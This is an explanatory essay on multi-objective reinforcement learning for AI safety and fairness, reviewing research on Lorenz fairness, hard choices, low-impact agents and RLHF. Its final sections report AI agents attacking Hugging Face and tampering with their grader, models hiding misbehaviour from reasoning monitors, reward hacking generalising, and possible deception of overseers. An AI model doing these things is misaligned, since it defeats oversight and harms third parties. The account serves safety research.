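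Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by treating each objective as an agent with its own interests. They select a policy by a voting rule or by looking for an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its own choice. Hayes and colleagues reject this, writing that "Objectives are not agents". People may care about one objective far more than another, or care about one only until another reaches a safe level. A vote among objectives ignores both possibilities and guarantees nothing about the users' utility. The outcome also depends on how engineers divide up the objectives. If they replaced flood safety with separate objectives for the depth and the duration of floods, safety would have two votes out of three, although nobody's values had changed.

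### Fairness between groups

Hayes and colleagues do allow the reverse, in which an agent treats the welfare of each person or group as an objective. This makes it possible to rule out some unfair policies before anyone chooses. Suppose one policy gives two groups benefits of (2, 6) and another gives them (4, 5). Neither dominates the other, because the second group does better under the first policy. To compare them for fairness, one sorts the benefits from lowest to highest and takes running sums:

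$$(2, 6) \rightarrow (2,\ 2+6) = (2, 8) \qquad\qquad (4, 5) \rightarrow (4,\ 4+5) = (4, 9)$$

The first number is what the worst-off group receives, and the last is the total. The second policy is better on both, so it Lorenz-dominates the first. The name comes from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to describe income inequality. A transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one always counts as an improvement if it does not reverse their order.

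*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, including Roijers, 2024) builds a learning algorithm on this idea. Its agent plans a new public transport line through Xi'an or Amsterdam, cell by cell on a map. The researchers divided the cells into two to ten groups by average house price, and each group's reward is the share of its travel demand that the line meets. A neural network receives a target for each group and learns to reach it by imitating the agent's better attempts. The algorithm favours attempts near the Lorenz front, which is smaller than the Pareto front used by the earlier version in the COVID-19 study.

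In the Xi'an experiments, the earlier method returned fewer than ten policies with up to three groups but more than sixty with ten groups. The basic version of the new method stayed below ten throughout. As expected, it also scored higher on a measure that combines total benefit with equality, since it was designed to find equal outcomes. More tellingly, with seven or more groups it also did better on two general measures that do not reward equality, apparently because the earlier method had too many policies to learn at once. The experiments were all simulated, and no planner or resident chose a line.

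A planner can also relax the requirement with a setting called λ, which ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the full Lorenz test applies, and at 1 a weaker test compares only the sorted benefits. In the example above, the policy with benefits (2, 6) drops out when λ is 0.5 or less and stays on the list when λ is higher. This gives a council some control over how strict the test is, but its members would need someone to explain what a given value of λ means.

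A policy can pass the Lorenz test and still be unfair. Michailidis and colleagues point out that (3, 4) doesn't eliminate (8, 0), because 8 is a higher total than 7, even though one group gets nothing. They therefore tested versions of the algorithm that steer learning towards more balanced results. The test also treats the groups as interchangeable, so (2, 6) and (6, 2) count as equally good even if a city wants to favour its poorest districts. Because the researchers defined the groups by house price, a line that served every price band equally could still be useless to people in wheelchairs.

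### Options that nobody can rank

So far, each person has had a ranking of the options, even if the group did not. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that people often have no such ranking. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The student found neither option better, but they were not equally good either, because a slight improvement to one would not have settled the choice. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Preferences over them violate completeness, the first of the five axioms behind the single reward.

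Wang argues that an AI agent cannot recognise these cases. A weighted sum always ranks two options or gives them equal scores. A Pareto front includes both, but it does the same with options that are easy to rank. For example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both undominated if cake is one of the objectives. Wang grants that Pareto methods are not meant to make the final choice, but objects that no later step distinguishes these cases from easy ones either.

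The objection is much weaker if people choose from the list themselves, because they can recognise a hard choice. It is more serious for preference elicitation. Zintgraf and colleagues built their tool on the assumption that the user has a utility function, and it treats inconsistent answers as noise. When a traffic expert picks different settings on two occasions, the tool cannot distinguish whether the expert made a mistake, found the settings equally good or could not rank them. The objection also applies to Roijers's premise that every user's utility comes down to a single scale, because a person can choose between two incommensurable options without ranking them.

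People cannot always make the choice themselves. Wang notes that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous. As a possible remedy, Wang suggests giving the agent several reward functions with slightly different weights, each a permissible way to balance the objectives. The agent prefers an option if all the functions favour it, and the choice counts as hard if they conflict.

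If the two functions give irrigation weights of 0.45 and 0.55, for example, reservoir policy B scores higher than A under the first and lower under the second. The rankings still conflict if A's irrigation rises from 10 to 10.5, just as a slight improvement would not have helped Sartre's student. Wang has not tested the idea, but it would suit an agent with vector rewards, which could apply many sets of weights to the same values. People would still have to agree on which weights are permissible.

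## Would separate rewards make advanced AI safer?

In their reply to "Reward is enough", Vamplew, Roijers and colleagues argue that building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, on a single reward would create an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. A bad trade-off by such a capable agent could do far more damage than one by an agent that plans walking routes.

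### From pebbles to paperclips

Silver and colleagues illustrated their hypothesis with an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might study the tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles or found a company. They meant to show how a simple reward could produce broad intelligence, but Vamplew and colleagues find the example strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. In both cases the reward covers only one thing, so the agent has no reason to spare anything else.

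They therefore want safety and ethics to be separate objectives. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley would add the law and social norms. They accept that such objectives sometimes conflict, for instance when the safest action is illegal.

Adding a safety reward does not determine how much safety counts. If harming a person counts as a loss of 1,000 pebbles in a weighted sum, an agent that can gain 1,001 pebbles by doing so scores higher if it does. A utility function that counts pebbles only while harm stays below a limit rules out this trade. But a designer could build the same rule into a single reward at the end of the run, as in the case of the cautious water board. The protection comes from measuring harm and refusing to accept it in exchange for other gains, and separate rewards are a convenient but not necessary way to do this.

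Less dramatic agents raise the same problem. Vamplew and colleagues describe software that trades a household's solar power on a local market. The software might earn the highest reward by bluffing in its bids, but society would not accept an agent that manipulates the market.

Another way to restrain an agent is to let it stop at an acceptable result. Vamplew and colleagues note that some AI safety researchers prefer this to unlimited maximisation. Roijers seems to agree. According to the host's summary of a podcast interview with him, he considers "good enough" outcomes more practical, and perhaps more ethical, than perfection. The summary does not explain who decides what is good enough. The idea also does not require several rewards, because an engineer could stop rewarding the pebble collector after 100 pebbles. Even then, an agent that maximises its chance of having 100 pebbles would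 have a reason to keep guarding and recounting them.

### When should an agent hand the decision back?

Vamplew and colleagues expect agents to face trade-offs that nobody foresaw during training. If an agent can estimate how uncertain it is about which trade-off people want, it can pass a doubtful decision to a responsible person or shut down safely. Their example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises an animal, but it has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. If it cannot reach anyone, it may shut the factory down. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report what it did.

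This is a sensible rule, but following it takes more than separate rewards. The agent also needs a reliable estimate of its own uncertainty, and Vamplew and colleagues say little about how to get one. An agent with a single reward could also defer if it were uncertain what that reward should be. Separate rewards do make the agent's question more useful, because it can present the choice as one between the parrot and a day's production. The example also assumes that somebody made animal safety an objective. Otherwise the system would detect no conflict and keep the line running.

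### Broken bottles and open doors

Roijers's allies have tested safety objectives in small simulated tasks. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley and Bignold (2021) gave agents one reward for the task and another for leaving their surroundings undisturbed. The second reward is based on changes in a score for the state of the surroundings, so an agent can regain lost points by repairing its damage. The designers don't have to list in advance what might go wrong. In one task, the agent can reach its goal in six moves by leaving two doors open, in eight by closing them behind it, or in ten by walking around them. The designers want it to take the eight-move route, but the task reward gives no points for closing the doors.

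The researchers compared several versions of this agent with an ordinary single-objective one, and scored them all on a measure of what the designers really wanted, which was hidden from the agents. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley's remark about the extra tuning that single-objective agents needed appears to be based on this work. The experiments also showed that the multi-objective agents' non-linear rules for choosing actions worked badly when value estimates were noisy, as a learning agent's always are to some degree.

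*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) reused four of the tasks. Smith also co-authored the reply to "Reward is enough" with Roijers. In the BreakableBottles task, an agent carries bottles along a corridor until it has delivered two. It can save a trip by carrying both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on a square along the way. A dropped bottle breaks permanently and takes 50 points off the hidden score.

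The best agent from the earlier study first brings safety up to a fixed threshold and then maximises the task reward. Smith and colleagues replaced the threshold with several smooth curves. The most successful one converts the expected total *x* on each objective as follows, and the agent then combines the results:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

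The curve weights losses much more heavily than gains. An action worth 5 on the task and −2 on safety has a plain sum of 3, but the curve turns the two values into about 1.8 and −6.4, for a total of about −4.6. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent chooses that over the action. The table gives average hidden scores over 5,000 training runs of BreakableBottles.

| Setting | Threshold agent | Curve agent |
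|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 2.55 | 5.57 |
| Task reward multiplied by 100 | 2.04 | 5.38 |
| Safety reward multiplied by 100 | −0.21 | −4.33 |
| Safety reward divided by 100 | 1.67 | 0.03 |

The curve agent did better with the original rewards, mainly because it made fewer mistakes while learning. After training, the agents were almost equally good, and none was clearly best across all four tasks. The last two rows show that changing the units of the safety reward can reverse the result, so designers still have to set the scale of that reward correctly. Every agent in this study received separate rewards, so the comparison gives no evidence on whether separate rewards are safer than a single reward.

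Smith and colleagues also suggest a simple rule for when an agent should ask a human for help. With dozens of objectives, almost any action will be bad for one of them, so a cautious agent may end up doing nothing. Under the rule, the agent should ask when the curve rules out an action it would have chosen using a plain sum and it has no other usable plan. The action worth 5 and −2 would meet this condition if the only alternative were to do nothing. The rule is easier to apply than an estimate of uncertainty, but they have not tested it.

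### Good on average or good every time?

An agent can have a low average number of violations and still behave terribly in a few runs. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) studied this in Craftax, a survival game. Cows and other harmless creatures are easy food, but one version of the game counts killing them as a violation. In 95% of games, an agent without restrictions killed at least one of these creatures.

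The researchers gave their preferred agent a budget of one kill per game. Its utility depends on its game score *G* and its number of kills *v*:

$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(1.5 - v)\big)\,G - v$$

The function σ is close to 1 when its input is well above 0 and close to 0 when its input is well below. With a game score of 34, the utility is 34 after no kills, 32.9 after one and −1.9 after two, so a second kill cancels the entire game score. The agent maximises the average of these utilities, which is the ESR criterion. Singh and colleagues compared this agent with one trained on a weighted sum and with one whose penalty for killing rises whenever its average number of kills exceeds a limit.

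| Agent | Average game score | Games with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Part of the weighted-sum agent's much worse result comes from a lenient weight, since it killed nearly twice as often per step as the other two agents. With a stricter weight, its worst tenth of games averaged 1.18 kills at a score of 32.9. The agent with a limit on the average is a fairer comparison for the budget agent, and the difference between those two is small. It was much larger in another version of the game, which penalised cutting too much wood. There the budget agent committed more than one violation in 10% of games, against 55% for the agent with the average limit, although Singh and colleagues consider this a weaker test.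 All the results come from one game, with three training runs per method.

The study supports judging each run separately when good conduct in one run cannot undo harm in another. It does not show that the agent itself needs a vector reward. Building on a method that Roijers co-wrote, Singh and colleagues let the agent see its running totals and paid it a single number at each step, equal to the change in its utility:

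$$r_t = u(\mathbf{R}_t) - u(\mathbf{R}_{t-1})$$

Here **R** stands for the running totals, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole game. They also help with a drawback of the water board's single reward, which arrived only at the end of the year. But the sum is exact only if later rewards aren't discounted. With the discounting used in the main experiments, the game score could be off by three or four points.

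### How language models learn from comparisons

Developers of language models often obtain the reward from people's judgements, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score *R*. The usual assumption is that the probability of somebody preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

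$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

A one-point lead, for example, means a 73% chance. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

The score is a scalar reward and can hide disagreement. If half the people prefer a cautious answer and half prefer a frank one, the reward model gives both answers the same score, although nobody considered them equally good. But a scalar score is more flexible than a fixed weighted sum, because a reward model trained on human judgements can reflect different trade-offs in different situations (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, *Alignment by Socialization*, 2026). Roijers's objection to weighted sums therefore applies only partly to language models.

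Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) keep such judgements separate in *LEMUR*, though so far they have tested the method on simulated robots rather than language models. Several teachers compare short clips of a robot's behaviour, and the program learns a reward model for each teacher. It then trains a set of policies that weight the teachers differently, so that each stakeholder can pick one. In one task, one teacher wants a robot to run fast and the other wants it to save energy. A version that pooled all the comparisons into one reward model made little progress, while LEMUR came closest to the performance of an agent given the teachers' true rewards.

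This is close to what Roijers proposes, but nobody in the experiments chose between policies. Scripted programs played the teachers, and each teacher was scored on whichever policy suited them best. That measure favours any method that offers several policies, and it is of little use when everyone has to share one. In a small human trial, the researchers acted as the teachers and each compared 200 pairs of clips, which tested the learning but not the choice of policy. Each reward also represents a teacher rather than an objective, so a stakeholder could see whose wishes a policy favours, but not how much speed it gives up to save energy. Adikari and colleagues mention other work that applies several objectives to language models, but say that it does not both learn a separate reward from each teacher during training and produce a set of policies to choose from.

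Leading laboratories also put some priorities in writing. Brennan and colleagues describe how OpenAI's instruction hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions. A rule of conduct can thus override a user's request, however valuable the task, much like an objective with absolute priority. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses written principles to guide how a model revises and evaluates answers during training. Written priorities are easier to inspect and criticise, as Roijers would want, but the developers set them before anyone can compare the results. None of the methods that Brennan and colleagues describe has a user or overseer compare what several trained models achieve and choose one.

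Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, favour separate rewards for moral values but note that different moral objectives usually lack a common scale. A Pareto front therefore does not determine which policy to use, and that choice is hard to make by calculation.

### Can an agent learn the trade-off instead?

Brennan and colleagues share Roijers's objection to fixing trade-offs in advance, but they would let the agent learn them from experience. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. A weighted sum fails here because a valuable enough task outweighs any rule. In one experiment, an agent using a weighted sum broke a rule with probability 0.01 when the task was worth 1 and 0.999 when it was worth 6, in situations where people never rewarded breaking it.

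Their learning agent keeps a record for each type of situation. If the environment has rewarded the task in *k* of *n* cases, the agent chooses the task with probability

$$\frac{1 + k}{2 + n}$$

After 139 cases in which people always rewarded good conduct, this comes to 1/141, or 0.7%. Over those cases, the agent breaks the rule about 4.5 times on average, which would be far too often if each violation flooded a town. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend a built-in prohibition where designers are sure people would never reward the action.

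Further training can also undo what the agent has learned. If 21 more cases reward only the task, the probability of breaking the rule rises to 22/162, or about 14%. Small neural networks that learned only from the latest case did far worse, breaking the rule more than 97% of the time after three or four such cases per situation. Under Roijers's proposal, a council might choose a careful policy from a list, but that choice may not last if engineers keep training the agent for task success alone.

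Brennan and colleagues' model does not show that learning a trade-off is better than letting people choose one. They criticise the weighted sum, which Roijers also criticises, and their agent cannot ask for clarification or defer to anyone. They also acknowledge that the agent learns whatever its environment rewards, whether or not people ought to want it.

### Gaming, missing objectives and learned goals

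Dividing a reward into parts does not make the parts harder to game. Adikari and colleagues write that the difficulty of specifying a reward remains in multi-objective methods and recurs for each objective. Brennan and colleagues describe a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents worked on cybersecurity tasks. Around 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them; separate grades would not have helped if the agents could tamper with all of them.

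A separate penalty for misbehaviour can teach an agent to hide it. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment that penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

Smith and colleagues' partial reply is that an agent gains less by pushing one flawed measure to an extreme if the measures are only loosely related and the utility function lets none of them dominate. Their experiments did not test this claim, though it seems plausible for an agent that exploits a flaw in a single measure. This arrangement offers no protection against an agent that controls the grader.

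A vector of rewards can leave out an objective that nobody thought of, just as a single reward can. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its designers had overlooked the rug. The review and adjust cycle would let them add the rug as an objective afterwards, which is adequate when the damage can be repaired but not when it is irreversible.

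A general penalty for disturbing things, like the one in the low-impact experiments, could protect the rug without anyone naming it. But Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that such penalties can create bad incentives, such as an incentive to stop other agents from making irreversible changes. They trace some of these incentives to the state the designer compares the outcome with, and others to how the designer measures the difference. Their own method changes both. A later review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), found that important problems remained unsolved.

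A trained model may also fail to pursue the rewards its developers gave it. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and others (2025), which Brennan and colleagues cite, models trained to exploit coding tests later behaved badly in unrelated safety tasks, so they had learned more from the training than how to pass tests.

A value vector describes what a policy achieves in the situations where people have measured it, so it can miss such a mismatch. Some of Brennan and colleagues' small networks always followed a rule across the range of stakes they had trained on. When the task became twice as valuable as anything in that range, they broke the rule with a probability of 0.69 or 0.83, depending on their training. Anyone choosing from a list of policies would have seen a perfect record on conduct. Someone would have had to think of testing the policies at higher stakes to expose the problem.

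Vamplew and colleagues concede that human oversight may fail if an AI system becomes much more intelligent than people. Such a system might be motivated to deceive its overseers and be very good at it, or its reasoning might be too complex for them to follow. They still think attempting oversight is better than not trying, and they expect a multi-objective system to be more transparent than a single-objective one. That advantage would shrink if the system could falsify the values it reports. They accept that their approach doesn't guarantee people could manage a superhuman system, and conclude that research towards building one needs careful ethical consideration.
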